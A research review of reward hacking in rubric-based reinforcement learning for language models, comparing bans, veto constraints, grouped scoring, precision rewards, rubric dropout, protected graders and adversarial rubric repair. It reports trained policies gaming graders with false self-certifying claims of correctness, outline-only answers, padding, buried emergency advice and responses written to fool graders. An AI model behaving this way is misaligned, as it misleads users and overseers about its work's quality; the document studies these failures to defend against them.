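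Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty that explicitly covered it was added.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. But two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and their scores showed gains of 0.46 and 0.64 by the end of training, compared with 0.45 in GLM's. The penalties improved the style of the replies more than their clinical accuracy. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on the scale for avoiding repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which many of the penalties target, while clinical accuracy rose from 3.54 to 3.73.

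Starting a reply with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies start that way. But the grader scores one reply at a time, so the instructions for writing penalties limit them to faults visible in a single reply. Bans of this kind therefore push a habit towards zero instead of towards a sensible rate.

Penalising a filler word does no harm, but penalising explanations may. Four of the 20 counselling penalties target replies that explain why an exercise works. They differ only slightly in wording, although the system was supposed to reject duplicates, and only some make an exception for a patient who asked for the explanation.

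### Constraints for a single prompt

Bans can also be much narrower. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with prompt-specific rubrics and repairs them one prompt at a time. At each training step, a grader compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote with the rubric in view. If the grader judges that the response satisfied a criterion only superficially, it rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint tagged "[Resist]".

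In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The new constraint was "Is the generated script a sports broadcast or announcement script, not a programming script?" In another case, the policy mixed Chinese characters into its answer to an Arabic prompt, and the new constraint required Arabic throughout.

Each [Resist] constraint is a veto, so a response that breaks one gets a reward of zero. Two methods from 2025 had used similar rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, by Huang and colleagues, included a rubric for defence against reward hacking. *AdvancedIF*, in its experiments on instruction following, also tested whether reshaping the reward reduces hacking. Li and colleagues write that veto-style rewards were effective in both, but class both methods as static because the rubrics stayed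 fixed during training.

Their own experiments separate the effects of the method's parts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on Arena-Hard-2.0 and two tests of instruction following. "Repairs" means the rewritten criteria and the [Resist] constraints together.

| Reward | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt-specific rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| The same, plus two general anti-hacking criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.94 |
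| Repairs, with veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Repairs, without veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Repairs, without reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Sharper quality criteria, no repairs | 9.3 | 81.1 | 2.98 |
| Repairs and sharper quality criteria (CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The veto helped on all three tests, since a response could no longer make up for a violation elsewhere.

The reference answer mattered more on the two instruction-following tests. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the grader's decisions about hacking when the grader could see a reference answer, and with 65.3% when it couldn't. Human annotators who checked 200 cases agreed with 99.1% and 67.1%, respectively. A mistaken constraint with a veto gives good answers a score of zero, which probably explains why repairs without a reference answer did worse on these tests than no repairs.

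Two fixed anti-hacking criteria did about as well as the repairs on InfoBench and FollowBench. They added almost no overhead, while the full method made each training step 41% slower. Li and colleagues describe repeat runs for the full method but not for these variants, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Bans also contributed less than better positive criteria on Arena-Hard-2.0, and they give the policy no direction for improvement beyond avoiding the banned behaviour. When the grader found no hacking, CARE identified the main difference in quality between the top response and the reference answer and wrote a sharper criterion based on it. For a question about music and plant growth, it changed a request for "specific studies" into a request for at least two named ones. Sharpening criteria in this way, without the repairs against hacking, raised the score from 2.0 to 9.3, though the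 policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 200 and then fell. With the repairs alone, the win rate stayed fairly steady but levelled off lower.

### Claims of correctness

Li and colleagues list several exploits, including commentary on the response itself, such as a closing remark that "The assistant has demonstrated excellent skills". Kimi K2's Explicit Justification rule targets the same habit, and the hack-check layer in K2's training on complex instructions is a further safeguard. *Kimi K2* describes that layer in one sentence and does not give its wording, explain how it affects the reward or compare results with and without it.

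Explicit Justification counts against any claim of success, true or not, while the hack-check layer concerns only false ones. Under the hack-check layer, a programmer's assistant could still report that all the tests pass if they do. But that layer can work only where the grader can verify the claim, which is easier for a word limit than for the quality of an essay.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward empty claims can earn in *OPD Before RL*. They compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning with rubrics on science questions. The baseline model first imitated complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. The other model wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both then trained against the same grader, Qwen3-32B.

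After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, many of the baseline's responses claimed to include a derivation but did not. One such response to a physics problem claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, added "The response meets the rubric criteria", and received full marks. The other model gave actual formulas for the same problem and scored 0.648.

A keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of 4,096 baseline responses. The team had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The average for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404.

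The grader could evidently recognise a missing derivation when asked to look for one. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that graders broke an explicit instruction about compound criteria, so the requirement to quote evidence may have helped more than the ban on claims. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which helped more.

For the other model, regrading lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. That is weak evidence that the stricter instructions treat honest answers fairly, because the team regraded only the 1.7% of its responses that the search had flagged. The regrading also took place after training. It shows how much undeserved credit the old instructions had given, but nobody trained a policy against the new ones.

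A second baseline suggests what a model might learn to do if claims of correctness were banned. In this baseline, the larger model wasn't told to maximise its score. The trained model learned to write outlines, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications" in place of the discussion. An outline on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The ban wouldn't cover these outlines, because they contain no claims.

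For their final comparisons, Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote longer instructions that name both tricks, along with copied keywords and padding. The instructions also list features the grader should not penalise, including headings and completed derivations, and say that the grader must still count real evidence in a response that also contains a self-certifying sentence.

That is close to the opposite of a veto. The grader gives no credit for a boast but doesn't penalise it, so a policy has no incentive to start boasting or to stop. True and useful reports of success also go unpenalised, whereas Explicit Justification could penalise them.

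### The next trick

A list of bans covers only the tricks that someone has already noticed, and banning one may lead the policy to another. Li and colleagues' experiments illustrate the first problem. With the ordinary fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general anti-hacking criteria delayed the decline until about step 220.

Baldo and colleagues tried a more thorough fix. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the better reply had none of the faults Dynalize had found in counselling, then retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it too, and its reward rose while its MindEval scores fell. Dynalize found 15 faults in this policy, which the team describes as mostly different from the earlier ones.

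Their descriptions suggest more overlap than that, since the new list again includes stacked questions, menus of options, long restatements of the patient's words and lectures on clinical evidence. At least part of the failure may therefore be that 15,000 examples didn't remove the old biases. One clearly new entry is a reply of a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Earlier penalties had mostly targeted wordiness, so correcting one fault may have encouraged its opposite, though the experiment can't confirm this.

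Both teams answer the objection by changing the rules during training. With CARE, the win rate against the reference answers rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three runs. The reference answers also guided the repairs to the rules, but the policy's win rate against an unrelated model rose too, from 30% to 69% over the same steps. Dynalize also finished with much better results than training without penalties.

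Even an updated rule is added only after the exploit it forbids has appeared. Li and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training in which each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η·r), where r is its reward and η the step size, then rescales the probabilities. The log ratio of two responses' probabilities therefore changes at each step by η times the difference in their rewards, so errors in the rewards accumulate over training.

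Suppose that an honest answer deserves 0.7 and gets it, while a boastful answer deserves 0.5 and gets 0.9. They start out equally likely, and η is 1. The boastful answer gains 0.2 per step on the logarithmic scale, so after ten steps it is about 7.4 times as likely as the honest one. The time needed to undo this depends on how the new rule enters the reward:

| Rule added after step 10 | Reward for the boastful answer | Steps until the two are level again |
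|---|---|---|
| Withhold the undeserved credit | 0.5 | 10 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Veto | 0 | 3 |

None of these rules helps once every response in a group contains the exploit. CARE's repairs are also delayed, because each one applies to a single prompt and takes effect only when that prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later in the team's experiments.

Removing a ban can be premature too. Dynalize retires a penalty once no sampled response triggers it, which keeps the list short. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later retired, and added again at step 45. The reward model hadn't changed, so long stories could earn high rewards again once the penalty was gone.

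Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent a trick that hasn't yet appeared in the policy's responses. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts, and presents this as a complement to fixes made during training. Repairing the rubric in advance can keep the policy from ever learning some tricks, but it requires guessing which defects a policy will exploit.

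### The cost of banning doubt

A ban that works as intended can still make answers worse. The K2 team's note on limitations gives two reasons why the rubrics may favour overconfident answers. They ban hedging and disclaimers, and they reward direct, decisive answers when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation. The core rubric on Clarity and Relevance rewards such answers when a choice is involved, so lifting the ban would remove only some of the pressure towards overconfidence.

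Neither published prescriptive rule mentions hedging, but the team evidently believed that its critic was lowering scores for it, since the team's note describes hedges as "often penalized as non-informative or performative". The cause may have been an unpublished third rule or a broad reading of Explicit Justification. The word "often" suggests that the critic had some discretion, and is harder to reconcile with a strict veto.

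The note also doesn't establish that K2 is overconfident. The team describes a possible side effect but doesn't measure it, for example by checking how often K2 is wrong when it expresses no doubt. Because Moonshot AI released the model, outsiders could test part of this by asking K2 to choose between answers that differ only in a hedge, with and without the five rubrics. If K2 preferred the unhedged answers more often with the rubrics, the published wording would be enough to produce the effect. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the critic may have had other instructions during training.

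Two answers might give the same deadline for a tax form, with one adding "I might be wrong". If the critic can't check the date, the ban on hedging decides the pairwise comparison, and the confident answer wins whether the date is right or wrong. The policy then learns to drop hedges on hard questions as well as easy ones. Doubt is often justified on questions as hard as those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which K2 answered 31.0% correctly.

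There are still good reasons to distrust hedges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, safety criteria that a stock disclaimer can satisfy carried 8.4% of the weight, and Shan and Shao point out that such a disclaimer needs no real reasoning about safety. Under the rules K2's team describes, a disclaimer would tend to lose reward. Neither system makes the reward depend on whether the warning suits the case.

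Dynalize produced its own bans on hedging. One counselling criterion penalises observations that open with a disclaimer, such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark", on the grounds that a disclaimer makes the reply less direct and confident. Inviting the patient to disagree may be good counselling practice. The MindEval scores show no harm from the penalty, but none of the five scales measures whether the counsellor's confidence was warranted.

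A narrower rule could forbid hedges that would fit any answer and allow those that name what is uncertain. For example, it would allow "The deadline is 31 January, but I'm not sure whether it moves if that is a Sunday", which gives the user something to check. A grader can apply this rule to a single response, but the rule can't show whether the policy expresses doubt where it tends to be wrong. To find that out, a developer has to compare many responses with known answers. The K2 team writes that future versions may handle calibrated uncertainty in finer detail.

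## Changing how the rubric is scored or trained on

A developer can also counter reward hacking without writing new bans. Between May and October 2026, five teams published methods that change how criteria scores are combined, how often each criterion counts, what the grader is given, or how much a rubric is tested before training.

### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), targets compensation, in which a response makes up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria. In the paper's opening example, a policy trained on a weighted sum of rubric scores responds to a user who needs an ambulance, but the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The response loses no points for the delay, and much of the surrounding advice earns points.

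The team measured this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing.

ProRubric has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medicine these are ruling out an emergency, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

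R = sum of W_k·S_k / sum of W_k

W_k is the combined weight of the criteria in group k, and S_k is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric put them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). The language model also rewrites each group as a single description, ending with a failure clause that names a fault that voids the group, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent.

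Grouping changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and the policy meets two easy ones in 90% of its responses and a hard one in 20%, independently of each other. Under a weighted sum, improving any criterion by one percentage point raises the average reward by the same amount. Under grouping, the increase is proportional to how often the policy meets both of the other criteria, which is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an easy criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard one. Progress on the hard criterion therefore raises the reward 4.5 times as much. But if the policy never met the hard criterion, every response would score 0 on the group, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

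The team trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with model-written rubrics. Doubao-mini graded responses during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the results. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

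| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

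The groups don't have to be scored all-or-nothing. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3. A single overall mark did as well as ProRubric, and Gunjal and colleagues had also found such a mark better than a sum. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit in medicine without rewriting any rubrics. In science, where many criteria require a derivation, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of an 11.2-point loss, while grouping alone or an overall mark recovered at most 3.2.

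The policy trained with ProRubric still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds the group scores together, so extra material can still earn credit from another group, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. They were still better than the weighted-sum policy's answers. For the message "My baby has a fever", the weighted-sum policy wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 and met both. When two graders compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the decided cases, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

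Imitation raised appropriateness more than any of the rewards did. The team trained the same model to copy sample answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. The rubric only filtered the training data, as rubrics did when Moonshot AI taught K2 to use tools. However, scores on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, whereas they barely fell with ProRubric.

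Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule in their method, RLR3. They mark each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward falls to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, however well it does on the additional ones. Like any veto, this rule is sensitive to grading errors, but their rubrics have only about three criteria per question, and a program can check many of these. The rule would be riskier for a medical rubric with 30 criteria.

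### Scoring what the answer didn't need

Grouping reduces the reward for padding but mostly doesn't charge for it. *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026) does, with a reward called FORK. The team points out that an ordinary rubric score measures only how much of the wanted content a response contains. They add precision, the share of the response that was both correct and needed:

1. A language model splits the response into sentences and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
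2. The grader matches each criterion to the sentences that help to meet it. Each criterion has one credit to share equally among them, so two sentences that make the same point get half each.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the response, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
4. The grader separately marks each sentence as correct or incorrect. One false claim makes the whole sentence incorrect.
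5. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward combines P with coverage, C, in a weighted harmonic mean:

F = (1 + β²)·P·C / (β²·P + C)

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. With β at 1, a long answer that covers 90% of the rubric with 30% precision scores 0.45, while a shorter answer with 70% coverage and 70% precision scores 0.70. Scoring on coverage alone would favour the long answer. The team also tried a plain average of P and C, but the policy then lost coverage as it gained precision.

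They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, the same model and number of prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used in their medical runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded responses during training, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results on held-out prompts. The win rate compares the trained model with the untrained one and was judged without a rubric.

| Reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Characters |
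|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Comparison with the untrained model's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

On HealthBench, FORK's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for coverage only. In science, where the team set β to 1.25, the win rates were 61.5% for FORK and 38.6% for coverage only.

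One test in the table directly examines relying on prohibitions, by giving more weight to those already in these rubrics (the absence-based criteria). The extra weight barely shortened the answers and didn't improve precision. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the response is needed and every claim is correct, did little more.

A general criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, worked much better in the ProRubric experiments. Adding it to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did, and adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The test favours this criterion because the physicians' criteria cover almost the same things, so the team leaves it out of their method. They also gave it a weight of between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total.

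A criterion's wording may also matter. A long answer can rarely satisfy "every part is needed", so all 16 responses to a prompt may fail the criterion, leaving it unable to distinguish between them. FORK scores the same quality sentence by sentence, so cutting one useless sentence can raise the reward.

FORK's weakness is that it counts a sentence as needed only if the rubric calls for it. If the rubric for the fever question doesn't mention fluids, a correct and useful sentence about keeping the baby hydrated lowers the precision. The method also depends on judging whether sentences are necessary, which graders do poorly. When the team asked the training grader directly whether each sentence was necessary, its answers correlated only 0.53 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. A policy trained on those direct judgements won 44.0% of comparisons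 instead of 68.0%, so sharing credit among sentences helped.

The method could discourage self-praise without a rule against it. The sentence "This answer covers everything you asked for" would probably match no criterion and so count as unnecessary, though the penalty would be small in a reply of twenty sentences. "Great question!" might not be penalised at all if the system discards it as a greeting.

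### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

ProRubric and FORK still keep each prompt's rubric fixed. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) varies it during training:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The system drops a random fraction f of the prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three.
3. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that a response meets.
4. All 16 responses face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.
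5. At the next training step, the system draws a new selection.

Dropout adds no grading compute because the grader already reads the whole rubric in one call. Kimi K2.5 also varied its rubrics, but used several alternative rubrics instead of parts of a single rubric.

Averaged over many draws, and before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout shrinks a response's lead over its group by the factor 1 − f. It doesn't change which responses lead. What it adds is noise, with a variance of

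f·(1 − f) · sum of w²·δ²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the difference between the response's verdict and the group's average verdict. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1, with δ equal to 1 for each. At f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first response and 1 for the second. Training should therefore progress more slowly on tricks that exploit one criterion than on broad improvements. The team offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it is right, dropout delays an exploit without making it unprofitable.

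The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the team tested the model on prompts outside the training data, using 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions and 368 questions from ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses. The team used Sonnet only for these checks because it costs 20 times as much per token.

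Without dropout, the stronger grader's score for the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising and reached 72%. The next table gives the stronger grader's scores, with the last three columns averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and test | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
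| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, the policy trained without dropout was better at its peak than the dropout policies were later on. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more, if the developer could recognise that moment using an expensive grader or a signal such as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap.

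The medical gains may be noise. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4B model, comes from one of the few settings the team ran twice, and the other run scored 23.1, slightly below the policy trained without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they appear in all six comparisons and range from 2.1 to 7.0 points.

Ordinary dropout often fails to remove a requirement that several criteria repeat. One RubricHub rubric, on an elbow injury in small children, states the usual age range in several slightly different criteria. If three criteria repeat a requirement and dropout removes each one half the time, it removes all three together only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout at the same rate, but the 2.8-point gap comes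 from the weaker of the two 4B medical runs, and averaging the repeated runs reduces it to less than 1.

Neither version can add criteria that a rubric is missing. If nearly all the criteria reward including something, nearly every random half of them will too, and training will still reward the policy for padding its answers.

### Limiting what the grader can get wrong

The grader can also be fooled when the criterion itself is sound. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by having a program do as much of the grading as possible. For example, if a criterion concerns the time on a photographed clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model is given neither the photograph nor the correct time, so it can't fill in an answer that the response never gave. If a criterion needs interpretation, a language model compares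 the response with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, also without access to the image.

To test the grader, the team wrote 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each kind in the table. Each figure is the percentage of that kind that the grader wrongly credited.

| Setting | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
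| Grader sees the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits on what the grader sees | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checking by program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was between 94.6% and 95.3% in all four settings, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the difference. Lyu and colleagues gave the same warning about average accuracy in their work on loopholes. Even the best setting credited 18% of the responses written to fool it, and the audit didn't include training a policy under each setting.

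RLR3 hides the correct answer from a model that has to report what a response states, because the model does this better without it. When a model has to judge whether a response is adequate, it needs something to compare the response with, so RLR3 shows it a reference answer. The graders in the CARE experiments, who recognised reward hacking much better when they could see a reference answer, had this second kind of task.

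The team trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which reads images as well as text, on three public datasets in turn. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks of visual reasoning and reading.

| Training data | Verifiable rewards | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

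The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points are modest, and the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same 15 benchmarks. The results also give little evidence of how RLR3 compares with ordinary rubric rewards, because the baseline used no rubric. RLR3's lead might come from having more criteria, its rule for essential criteria or its protected grader.

### Attacking a rubric before training

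A rubric can also be at fault before any policy trains on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. A model-written rubric checked only that the answer was Paris, so a response that named Paris and placed it in Asia got full marks. Their method, RubricArmor (October 2026), looks for such responses in advance:

1. A language model writes a rubric for the prompt.
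2. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion and still be bad, and names its defect.
3. The grader scores the response. If it gets full marks, a separate judge decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. If so, a repair model revises the rubric.
5. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria have survived.
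6. The loop ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

The repairs mostly sharpen criteria instead of adding them. In one set of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

To measure rubric quality, Yang and colleagues used nine sets of pairs of responses, with one response in each pair known to be better, and counted how often the rubric gave the better response the higher score. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompt were right in 70.1% of cases, the best competing method in 74.0%, and RubricArmor in 77.1%. When RubricArmor's attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad responses, accuracy fell to 71.7%, and some repairs seem to have penalised good answers.

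The team then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
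| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks. A competing method led slightly in the other two, which were win rates for the 7B policy without a correction for length or style. Yang and colleagues take these results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since padding and heavy formatting are common exploits. Comparing the training reward with a stronger grader's scores during training, as the Rubric Dropout team did, would give more direct evidence.

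A policy trained to maximise the reward writes thousands of responses and may still find defects that the attacker missed. The judge can also wrongly confirm a defect, and the mistaken repair then becomes part of the reward.

### Prohibitions, and rubrics like K2's

Bans are still useful alongside these methods. ProRubric's failure clauses are effectively bans, and removing most of them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. A ban also takes fewer resources and is easier to inspect when the developer already knows which phrase to stop. The five methods are more useful against faults that are hard to describe in advance, such as an answer being too long. No published experiment compares all five with each other or with a well-designed set of bans.

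Almost all the tests used prompt-specific rubrics, so the results may not carry over to general ones like K2's. Grouping works when each criterion has a clear yes-or-no answer, but fluency and clarity are matters of degree, so someone would have to set a threshold for each. K2's critic may not need grouping if it already weighs its rubrics together when it compares two responses. FORK needs a list of the content a particular prompt calls for, which a general rubric doesn't provide.

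The FORK experiments came closest to testing K2's method with a reward that compared each response with the untrained model's answer. The grader gave one overall preference based on coverage, necessity and correctness, and the resulting policy won 65.4% of comparisons while keeping its answers short. This is encouraging for pairwise grading, but the evaluation closely resembled the reward, and the grader still had access to the prompt-specific criteria.

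Dropout could do harm with so few rubrics. Randomly dropping two of K2's five published rubrics at each step would remove Initial Praise, the rule against opening with compliments, 40% of the time. If the critic favours compliments, training would reinforce them at those steps. Rubric Dropout suggests exempting criteria that must always apply, but doesn't test this.

Initial Praise is a good candidate for RLR3's division of labour, because a program can do much of the checking. RubricArmor's attacker could also work on a general rubric. Each repair, good or bad, would then affect the reward for every prompt.

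## Whether graders apply the principle or its wording

A grader might decide whether a response meets a criterion by working out the criterion's purpose or by matching its wording against the response. In ordinary cases, the two methods usually give the same result. For example, "Good question!" breaks both the wording and the purpose of Kimi K2's Initial Praise rule.

A grader that applies the principle should give the same verdict when someone paraphrases the rule, moves it within the list or changes the rules around it. It should also correctly judge cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. For example, a grader applying a rule against flattery should catch "Experts rarely think to ask this", which contains no word of praise but flatters the user about as much as "Good question!" does.

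Stable verdicts aren't enough to show that a grader applies the principle, because a grader that always answered "no violation" would also be stable. Some changes of context should change the verdict. For example, a rule requiring thorough answers calls for less detail when the next rule limits answers to 100 words.

### One rule among 57

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether graders apply a rule differently when it appears among other rules. They took 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, and shortened each to a heading such as "Be warm" or "Do not lie". Six graders (Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) then judged 500 exchanges between a user and an assistant.

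Each grader judged every exchange in two ways, with a separate call for each rule and with a single call that listed all 57. In the single call, it gave a verdict on each rule and then on whether the response had broken any of them. The team repeated every call five times.

Depending on the grader, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates under the two procedures. In almost all of these cases, the grader found fewer violations when it saw the whole list. Many of the largest differences were on rules of style, such as "Be concise and conversational". But seeing the whole list also made all six graders less likely to find a violation of "No other objectives", a safety rule that bars a model from pursuing goals it wasn't given.

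In one exchange, an exhausted parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old and wanted no lecture about consulting doctors. The assistant called it generally safe for short-term use, gave a dose and said that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation, citing the dose and the personal recommendation. Given all 57 rules, it considered the same question and noted that the answer didn't suggest a paediatrician, but concluded "I don't see major violations" and marked the rule as unbroken.

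The grader considered the rule but applied a threshold of seriousness ("major") that appears nowhere in the text. A developer who read only the final verdict could not know this.

The study doesn't establish which verdict is right, because the Model Spec doesn't supply correct verdicts to compare against. A grader that sees a single rule may apply it too strictly. For example, if it were asked only whether a reply about melatonin was creative, it might well mark the reply down, although nobody wanted creativity. Some of the leniency may therefore be reasonable, most likely on the style rules. Leniency is harder to justify for a rule that was meant to apply regardless of what else is on the list.

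### Why longer lists produce more disagreement

To measure the effect on whole rulesets, the team scored a verdict of "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. A grader is inconsistent on an exchange s if

Y_C(s) ≠ max over i of Y_i(s)

where Y_C is its verdict on the whole ruleset and Y_i its verdict on rule i in a separate call. A single violation should make the overall verdict "yes". If no rule is violated but the grader is unsure about one, the overall verdict should be "unsure".

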